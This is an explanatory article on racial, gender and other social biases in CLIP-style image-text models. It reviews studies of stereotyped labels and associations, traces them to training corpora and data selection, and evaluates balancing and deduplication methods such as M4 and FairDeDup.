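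Crime labels have been more persistent. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenCLIP, a project that trains CLIP models on public corpora, on the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database. Everyone in the portraits has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. The researchers kept OpenAI's seven degrading labels but replaced the fourteen race and gender labels with one, "human being". The table gives the share of men whom two types of model labelled "criminal" after training on LAION-400M or on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B.

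| Model and corpus | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (ViT-B/16), LAION-400M | 89.0% | 84.1% | 62.6% | 41.8% |
| Medium, LAION-2B | 49.5% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Large (ViT-L/14), LAION-400M | 12.4% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Large, LAION-2B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 28.8% |

Black men received the label most often in every row. The rates are surprisingly high for other groups too, probably in part because a frontal portrait against a blank background resembles a police photograph, and because hardly anyone captions a picture "human being". Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the results.

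They conclude that larger corpora make racial stereotypes worse. The large model's results fit that conclusion, but the medium and small models changed in the opposite direction on the same two corpora. In the large model, training on the larger corpus mostly replaced one crime label with another for Black men. "Criminal" gained 63 points, "suspicious person" lost 65, and "human being" changed by one. The more serious change was for women, since "human being" fell by 41 points for Latina women and by 56 for White women.

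Results like these are volatile because the model multiplies the similarity between the picture and each label by 100 and then takes the exponential, so a label whose similarity is only 0.01 higher gets 2.7 times the probability. A small shift in the vectors can therefore change the top label for most of a group's faces at once.

### Whom CLIP treats as the default

Other researchers measure associations without making the model choose. They take two groups of pictures, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of words, *A* and *B*. For each picture *x* they calculate *s*(*x*), its average similarity to the words in *A* minus its average similarity to those in *B*. The effect size is

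$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of *s* over the pictures. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, *d* = 0.46 means that a random picture from *X* beats a random picture from *Y* about 63% of the time.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, adapted this from a psychological experiment on whom Americans unconsciously regard as American. They compared White faces in the Chicago Face Database with faces from each of the other groups, using words such as "we" and "ours" for *A* and "they" and "theirs" for *B*. A positive value means White faces are closer to the "we" words. They tested CLIP and two related models with different training data, BLIP and SLIP.

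| Model | Training data | White vs Asian | White vs Black | White vs Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | WebImageText, 400 million pairs | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| BLIP | 129 million pairs, mostly from LAION-400M | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| SLIP | 15 million Flickr pairs | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

Only the gap between White and Asian faces appears in all three models. CLIP shows no difference between White and Black faces, and in SLIP, Latino faces are closer to "we" than White faces are.

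The phrase "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" gave larger effects. CLIP matched it more closely with Asian faces (an effect of 1.19) and Latino faces (1.41) than with White ones, but only slightly more closely with Black faces (0.22). Immigrants do make up a larger share of Asian and Latino Americans than of White Americans, so the difference has some basis in fact. It becomes a problem when software applies it to individuals. Wolfe and Caliskan asked BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, whether each person was American. It answered yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people, though all of them had been recruited in the United States.

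*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested how often CLIP labels a face by race when a neutral label is available. Linguists call a form marked when it adds something to a default form, as "lioness" does to "lion". The study gave CLIP 86,744 FairFace photographs and let it choose between "a photo of a person" and the same phrase with a race added. CLIP chose the plain label for 47.9% of White faces, less than 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most 5.0% of faces in each of the Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups.

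With gender labels instead of racial ones, CLIP left 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women unmarked. With age labels, it left most people in their thirties and forties unmarked, but only 6.7% of those over 70. The differences by race and gender combine, so at every age CLIP left race unmarked for at least 40% of White men but fewer than 15% of Black women.

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured the average similarity between CLIP's vectors for pictures of different members of the same group. It was 0.573 for White faces and 0.626 for Indian faces, the highest of any race. Higher similarity suggests that the vectors carry more about what the group has in common and less about the individual. Earlier work on language models found the same pattern for rare names. Wolfe and Caliskan conjecture that OpenAI's frequency-based query list may have produced it in CLIP, but they could not examine WebImageText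 to check.

### One design, several corpora

Comparing models that share a design but differ in training data shows more cleanly what a corpus contributes. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier paper by much the same team as *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, makes this comparison for the large CLIP model, again using the eight-label test.

| Corpus | ImageNet | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
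|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebImageText | 75.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B | 75.4% | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

In the "criminal" columns, the results for WebImageText and LAION-400M, which each contain 400 million pairs, differ by six of the 93 Black men and one of the 104 Black women. OpenAI's word list and cap thus produced nearly the same result on this test as LAION's CLIP-score filter. But the model that filtered LAION-400M was trained on WebImageText, so some of the similarity could come from that training.

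The models trained on LAION-2B and LAION-400M differ greatly in skew, although the same organisation built both datasets by the same method. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs and a looser similarity cut-off, and its model was trained with a different batch size. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Ghate and colleagues tested 131 models for associations with pleasantness and found that the choice of corpus predicted the strength of the associations. Architecture, number of parameters and corpus size had no significant effect. The values for MetaCLIP, LAION and WebImageText were close together. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested whether 43 CLIP models form human-like first impressions of faces, and found that corpus size did have an effect. The studies may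 disagree because they measured different things. An average over many associations can stay level while some grow and others shrink.

When Ghate and colleagues represented racial groups by names or words, the models on average placed European Americans closer to pleasant concepts. When they compared photographs of faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average was reversed. A single score per corpus does not show such reversals, and two corpora with equal scores could differ on the test that matters to a user.

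### Word pairings in LAION-400M

When a training corpus is open, researchers can check whether a model's associations appear in the captions. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used four CLIP models to find the 100 FairFace photographs closest to each word on a long list, then looked for occupational stereotypes in part of LAION-400M as a possible source of the models' associations.

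Girrbach and colleagues had labelled the people in the whole corpus, so they could compare them with the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men's share of the people in those images was 57% higher than in the whole corpus. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large, and that of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. People perceived as Middle Eastern also had the largest share of captions with a negative tone, 40%.

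Many of these captions probably come from news reports about wars, trials and police work, where the person pictured may be a victim, an officer or a reporter. The model receives a face and a text containing the word "murder", with no information about the person's role.

The crime words match some model results but not others. The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION applied the "criminal" label most often to Black men, but in OpenAI's test, White faces received crime labels more often than Middle Eastern faces. OpenAI used a different corpus and different labels, and either could explain the mismatch.

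The match is much closer for gender. The share of women pictured with a word explains most of the variation in the models' gender associations, and results were similar for 12 CLIP models. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three points more of the variation. Girrbach and colleagues think that some of the remainder comes from indirect links. If "nurse" often appears with "caring", and pictures of nurses mostly show women, the model may associate "caring" with women even if the pictures that appear with "caring" are balanced.

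A model whose associations were all twice as strong as those in the corpus would fit the line as closely as one that copied them exactly, so a close fit does not show whether the model exaggerates. The fit also uses only the corpus left after selection, so it cannot show whether selection caused the skew. The share of women among pictures captioned "nurse" may have been the same in the pool before selection.

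Image generators inherit some of these pairings because they train on the same corpora or rely on CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 images with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which trained on parts of LAION-5B. Gender ratios in LAION-400M accounted for about 64% of the variation in the gender of the people depicted. Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to steer the generator VQGAN to turn each portrait in the Chicago Face Database into "an American person". Skin became lighter for every group before flags and bald eagles appeared, with pixel brightness rising 35% for Black people and 15.7% for White people. VQGAN had trained on paintings, which may have contributed. The bias extends to objects. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that adding "African" to a prompt produced houses in much worse condition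 than adding "American". All these generators date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What could have caused the skew

The simplest explanation is that the web is already skewed and selection passes the skew on. SLIP's Flickr pairs never went through OpenAI's list or a CLIP-score filter, yet SLIP shows the largest gap between White and Asian faces on the "we" words. Wang and colleagues' model trained on random English pairs leaned further towards one gender than their model trained on filtered pairs. Wolfe and Caliskan also found traces of real demographics when they used CLIP to pick the faces that best matched "someone who lives in" each US state. The racial mix of those faces accounted for 74% of the variation in census figures, though it overstated the Black population. We still lack the same measurement before and after selection. If Girrbach and colleagues'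 labels covered LAION's pool as well as its corpus, one could subtract the share of women among pictured sailors in the pool from the share in the corpus, and the difference would be the filter's effect.

Several authors attribute the skew to the query list because OpenAI drew it from English Wikipedia. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, found that CLIP tends to place mixed-race people in the lower-status group, as the American "one-drop rule" did, and they connect this with text gathered by way of an American website. But Wikipedia supplied only the search terms, and other people wrote the captions on other sites, so it is hard to see how the list would teach a model to classify mixed-race faces this way. Training two models on pairs selected from the same pool with different lists would test whether the list matters. Xu and colleagues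 trained models on pairs selected with a list drawn from captions but published no tests of them on faces.

The cap could more plausibly contribute to markedness. Suppose that "Hamar" is on the list, and that the pool has 2,000 photographs of Hamar people, half with captions that name them as Hamar. The program keeps all 1,000 of those, but only ten of the others if their captions contain only common words and each has a 1% chance of being kept. The share of these photographs whose caption names the person's ethnicity rises from 50% to 99%, and the model is rarely trained on a caption that describes a Hamar woman simply as a woman. Calling someone White does little to raise a caption's chance of being kept, because the word is so common.

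The cap is unlikely to explain much of the gap between 47.9% and 5.0%, because the markedness study uses broad labels such as "Black". That word has 33 million matches in MetaCLIP's pool, so it adds almost nothing to a caption's chance of being selected. The cap could matter for small peoples with rare names, but FairFace has no categories for them. Comparing Xu and colleagues' models with and without the cap, which were trained on the same matched pool, would test the cap's effect.

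A language filter could also produce markedness. Someone who captions a family photograph in Korean for Korean readers has little reason to mention that the family is Korean, while an English-language site may well mention it. An English-only filter discards the captions in which being Korean is the default. The available evidence suggests that putting other languages back is not enough. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) covers four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages and rejects the assumption that more languages automatically make a model fairer. It found that the amount of data available for a language, the language's grammatical gender and the model's design all affected the result. Those four models differ in much besides language. Pouget and colleagues' three models, trained on English-only, multilingual and translated versions of one collection, would make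 a better comparison, but the published scores are for places and objects, not people.

Finally, the training objective may amplify imbalances in the corpus. CLIP learns to pick the right text for an image from the texts in its batch. If most portraits in a batch show White people, "Asian" in a caption narrows the choice to a few pictures and "White" hardly narrows it at all, so encoding the rarer trait lowers the training loss more. On this account, even accurate captions would lead to tighter clusters for scarce groups. The opposite effects of LAION-2B on the medium and large models suggest that the corpus is not the only cause, although Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture across their 131 models. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training models on one corpus with different objectives or batch compositions, then running the same face tests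 on each. Girrbach and colleagues list sampling and optimisation among the factors that may change how much bias a model inherits, but did not test them because that would require training CLIP from scratch.

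## Balancing groups of people instead of words

Group balancing means adjusting training data so that groups of people, such as women or older people, appear in chosen proportions. The cap of 20,000 pairs per entry is a form of concept balancing, which sets limits for words instead of groups. Concept balancing is still in use. *WeLM-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, chooses pictures to cover a vocabulary of concepts evenly, whatever their raw frequency. Balancing words does not control who appears in the pictures for each word.

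### An invented corpus

Suppose a corpus has 3,000 image-text pairs, each showing one man or one woman, and the cap has left 1,000 pairs for each of three words. The table shows the corpus and two ways of correcting it.

| Word | Original corpus | A third of the men removed at random | Equal numbers for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 250 women, 750 men | 250 women, 500 men | 250 women, 250 men |
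| nurse | 900 women, 100 men | 900 women, 67 men | 100 women, 100 men |
| pilot | 50 women, 950 men | 50 women, 633 men | 50 women, 50 men |
| Total | 1,200 women, 1,800 men | 1,200 women, 1,200 men | 400 women, 400 men |

Removing 600 men at random gives 1,200 people of each gender, but 93% of the pilots are still men. It also leaves the words unbalanced, with 967 pairs for "nurse" and 683 for "pilot". Keeping equal numbers of men and women for each word breaks the link between gender and job, but it discards 2,200 of the 3,000 pairs. Only 100 pictures of pilots remain, so the model trains on far fewer images of cockpits, uniforms and aircraft. The developer could instead keep every pair and show the model each of the 50 pictures of women pilots 19 times, but the model would still learn about women pilots from only those 50.

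### What captions leave out

In the invented corpus, the developer knows who is in each picture. Real captions often leave this out, especially for people the writer regards as the default. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched for words about race in COCO, whose captions were written specially for the dataset. The caption writers used such words for 0.03% of the people who appeared White and 0.54% of those who appeared Black. When they did call someone white, about a quarter of the captions also mentioned a person of another race.

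Differences like these can make the larger group look smaller in a count of race words. COCO has about 7.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one. If a corpus had the same ratio of White to Black people, captions at these rates would mention Black people's race 2.4 times as often as White people's. A developer who relied on that count would remove pictures of Black people to balance the corpus.

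*Marked Personas* (2023) cites earlier research showing that US texts in general, not just captions, typically mention race only for people who are not White. Asking a model to write new captions may not help. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), models often used the word "Black" when describing Black people but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for White people.

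Captions are also a weak source of gender labels. An earlier team had labelled COCO images by checking whether the captions contained "man" or "woman", leaving out images whose captions contained both. Zhao and colleagues paid people to label the images and got a clear answer for 10,780 of them. The caption method had correctly labelled only 3,591 of these, or a third. It rarely mistook one gender for the other, but it missed most of the images and labelled others in which the person was too small or both genders were present.

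A word search can match captions that don't mention people. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched COCO captions for words about people, and they list "A dog and a cat share a moment" as a match for "mom", which appears inside "moment". Web captions are usually less descriptive than COCO's, so a search of alt text probably misses more people.

### Labelling people with a model

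The alternative is to have a model label the people in the images, as Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M. A detector drew a box around each person, and the researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. Three vision-language models then labelled samples of the boxes. The researchers kept mainly the boxes on which all three models agreed, and trained a smaller classifier on them to label the other 200 million or so.

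On boxes held back from training, the classifier gave the agreed gender label 97.2% of the time and the agreed race or ethnicity label 87.4% of the time. These figures overstate its accuracy, because almost all the test pictures were ones on which three models had already agreed. On two human-labeled datasets, its accuracy on gender was 95% and 90%. On race and ethnicity, it agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, so a large part of the error comes from the categories themselves.

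The training pictures for race and ethnicity came from searching captions for words linked to each group, such as country names. A classifier trained on them probably recognises a Middle Eastern man in a headscarf more easily than one in a T-shirt.

The labels also raise ethical objections. A model assigns them from people's appearance, so they may differ from how those people describe themselves, and the two gender categories leave out non-binary people. A file listing the apparent race of millions of people could help someone profile them, and few of them are likely to have agreed to be in it. Girrbach and colleagues therefore share the gender and race labels only on request, with conditions. They argue that without such labels, nobody could trace a model's stereotypes to its training data. These objections are strongest against publishing labels for individuals, which a developer could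 avoid by deleting the labels after using them to select pairs.

### The "CLIP the Bias" experiment

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, separate two kinds of imbalance. Let *s* be 1 if a pair shows a member of a group and 0 if it does not, let *y* be 1 if the pair involves a given occupation, and let π be the share that the developer wants the group to have. Then

$$\text{representation bias}=\left|\pi-P(s=1)\right|$$

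$$\text{association bias}=\left|P(y=1\mid s=1)-P(y=1\mid s=0)\right|$$

With several groups and occupations, each measure is the largest value across them. In the invented corpus, with a target of one half, the representation bias is 0.10. The association bias is 0.69, the difference between the share of women who are nurses (75%) and the share of men who are (5.6%). Removing a third of the men at random reduces the representation bias to zero but leaves the association bias at 0.69, because 5.6% of the remaining men are still nurses.

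Their method, M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives each pair a weight *q*, the probability of keeping it. It makes the weights as equal as it can while holding the averages of *q*(*s* − π) and *q*(*s* − π)*y* close to zero for every group and occupation. With a target π of one half, each pair showing a woman pilot in the invented corpus adds half its weight to the sum for pilots, and each pair showing a man subtracts half of its weight. The sum is zero if the 50 pairs with women have a weight of 1 and the 950 with men have a weight of about 0.05. If no set of weights satisfies every condition, M4 allows some imbalance but penalizes it.

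The experiment balanced perceived gender across occupations. The researchers took labels from both an image classifier and the caption's words, because a caption can link a job to a gender that the picture doesn't show. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion English pairs, using either the original data or a balanced version that kept 90% of it. A third version also removed the links between gender and 42 other terms, such as "briefcase" and "helmet". They reasoned that a model could still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines mostly appear with men.

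One test of representation bias measured whether the models matched ImageNet pictures better with "man" or "woman". Most of these pictures show no people, so an unbiased model should favour neither word. Balancing reduced this bias, and adding the 42 terms reduced it further, but training on more of the original data did not. Balancing also weakened the association between gender and occupation in photographs of people, though adding the 42 terms made these results worse, probably because M4 could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The balanced models could still tell men from women about as well as the others, so they had not become less biased by losing the ability to recognise gender.

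Representation bias also depended on timing, and fell sharply if the last tenth of training used balanced data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether early or late. A developer can therefore correct a model's general bias toward "man" with a little extra training, but correcting the genders it associates with nurses and pilots takes much longer.

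Balancing improved the models' average results on classification tests but made them worse at matching photographs with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the balanced data contained about 25% fewer objects labelled "adult". When they removed pictures of people at random, without balancing anything, they got the same pattern of gains and losses. ImageNet has few pictures of people, whereas about 40% of COCO's images have captions that mention them, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would not notice the decline in caption matching.

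They also tried keeping those pictures and replacing words such as "gentlemen" with "people", which changed accuracy much less. This could work for gendered words, but if a developer replaced the name of a people in the same way, the model would never learn that name.

The final test used two SigLIP models, each trained on 10 billion examples after pairs whose image and text matched poorly were removed. To measure the gender gap, each model was given a sampled picture of a man and one of a woman and chose which better fitted an occupation. The gap is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

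| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap on FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap on UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap on MIAP (everyday photographs) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Balancing did not reduce accuracy here, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute to better data and a better model design. However, with a gap of 29.9 points, the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time. They conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to make a model fair. The filter for poor matches may have removed some groups' pictures more often than others', as the CLIP-score filter did in the CommonPool audit, but they didn't test for that. The experiment covers only perceived gender. Balancing race, age and region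 as well would add many more conditions and require removing more pairs.

### SigLIP 2 and later comparisons

Google DeepMind has since used the "CLIP the Bias" filtering method in a released model, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). The model was trained on filtered image-text pairs from WebLI, 90% from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The earlier large SigLIP model matched random pictures with "men" rather than "women" about 85.5% of the time, where 50% would be even. For SigLIP 2 at the same size, the preference for one gender was about 57.3%.

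The filtering is the most likely cause, but SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives, and Tschannen and colleagues did not train a version without the filter. The multilingual data probably doesn't explain the change. An earlier multilingual SigLIP was 37.3 points from an even split, compared with 7.2 for SigLIP 2 at the same size and resolution.

Differences by income and region hardly changed. For the large model, the gap in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points. Balancing gender adds no pictures of poor homes to the training data, so a bigger improvement would have been surprising. Tschannen and colleagues' fairness results don't include the association between gender and occupation, which was harder to correct in the earlier experiment.

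Making models larger is not a substitute for better data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* compares models on a hair-colour test in which blond men are usually the group with the lowest accuracy. When only model size changed, larger models scored an average of 0.56 points lower on the worst group. Models trained on DFN-5B, a corpus selected by a trained filter, had the highest worst-group accuracy, 86.2%. But DFN data was also linked to the strongest associations in Ghate and colleagues' tests, so a corpus can apparently improve a model's accuracy on a rare group and still lead it to learn stereotypes.

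### Removing near-duplicates

Developers also change who appears in a dataset when they remove near-identical images to save computing time. One widely used method, SemDeDup, turns each image into a vector and groups similar images into clusters. Within a cluster, it treats images above a chosen similarity as duplicates and keeps only the one furthest from the cluster's centre. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) used SemDeDup with CLIP vectors to remove half of LAION-400M.

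FairDeDup changes the rule for which duplicate to keep, using 110 descriptions of people that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each cluster, it tracks how closely the pictures kept so far match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the picture closest to the description with the weakest match so far. If a cluster of doctors has few women, for example, FairDeDup favours a picture of a woman. Because it treats each cluster separately, it cannot make up for a shortage of women doctors by keeping more women nurses.

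Slyman and colleagues trained one CLIP model on each version and tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 roles, mostly occupations. The table shows the percentage-point difference between two groups in how often the model recognised a person's role.

| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Men and women, worst role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
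| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst role | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened the gender gaps and slightly narrowed the age gaps. For skin tone, the average gap grew but the worst gap shrank. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in every row except the one for younger people. Both pruned models stayed within 0.2 points of the full-data model on ImageNet, counting an answer as right if it was among the top five guesses. The average gaps differ by only about a point and there is only one model per version, so chance could explain some of these differences.

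Slyman and colleagues obtained clearer evidence by counting people directly. They applied both methods to FACET's pictures, which human reviewers had labelled. SemDeDup lowered the share of people not labelled as men from 32.92% to 31.91%, and FairDeDup brought it back to 32.29%, recovering about two fifths of the loss. For people with darker skin, FairDeDup recovered about three quarters of the loss. In this test, keeping the picture furthest from the centre worked against underrepresented groups, although it might be expected to favour them.

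FairDeDup uses CLIP to match images with text descriptions of each group. CLIP often matches White faces more closely with "person" than with a racial label, so the descriptions may identify some groups less reliably than others. FairDeDup also cannot balance men and women if the clustering has put them in separate clusters.

### Which proportions to aim for

Any method for balancing groups needs a target share for each group. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open, because it may depend on how people will use the model. A developer could match each group's share of the world's population, give every group an equal share, or keep the proportions already on the web.

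The best argument for population shares is that they don't depend on how the developer divides people into groups. With equal shares for FairFace's seven racial categories, East Asian and Southeast Asian people together get two sevenths of the pictures, but only a sixth if the developer merges the two categories. Their combined share of the world's population is the same either way. But population shares still leave small peoples with few pictures. A people of 50,000 would get about 2,500 of 400 million image-text pairs, even if every pair showed a person.

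Equal shares are better for small groups because extra pairs help most where there are few. Suppose one group has a million pairs and another has a thousand, and accuracy rises by 6.2 points for each tenfold increase, as it did for objects in one model trained on LAION-400M. Moving a thousand pairs from the large group to the small one would raise the small group's accuracy by 1.9 points and lower the large group's by less than a hundredth of a point. Equal shares also suit pictures with no evidence about gender, for which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think a model should favour neither "man" nor "woman".

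But forcing equal results can make an image generator worse at following specific requests. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes a generator that researchers adjusted after training to draw men and women equally often as doctors. The adjusted generator often struggled to draw a male doctor when a user asked for one.

Keeping the web's proportions avoids having to label people by race or gender, discard useful pairs or decide what society should look like. It may also suit web search tools, whose users will be looking through similar pictures. The main objection is that the web's proportions favour people who post more, and selection has already changed them before training starts. A model trained on them also tends to treat the most common group as the default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites research in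 which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

For accuracy, a minimum number of varied pictures of each group probably matters more than the group's exact share of the data, because the benefit of each extra picture shrinks quickly. For stereotypes, a group's overall share matters less than which words its pictures are paired with, as the example of nurses and pilots shows.

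### Collecting new pictures

Balancing can only remove or repeat pictures that a developer already has. Adding new pictures can do more. For example, further training on Dollar Street helped close one model's income gap.

Collecting pictures is affordable on a small scale. GeoDE's images cost $1.08 each, and at that price 9,000 photographs of clay hearths would cost about $9,700. If the pattern for objects held, going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures would raise accuracy by about six points, though nobody seems to have tested this with newly collected pictures. Adding 1% to a corpus of 400 million pairs would cost about $4.3 million, excluding captions.

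Collecting new images also avoids some of the problems with labels, because participants can describe themselves and write their own captions. They can also consent to taking part. Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future image collections let people self-identify where possible. Collectors would need to reach homes that phone-based projects such as GeoDE miss.

A developer who trained a model on Dollar Street or GeoDE would need new photographs to test it, since a model can do well on pictures it was trained on without being able to recognise other homes.
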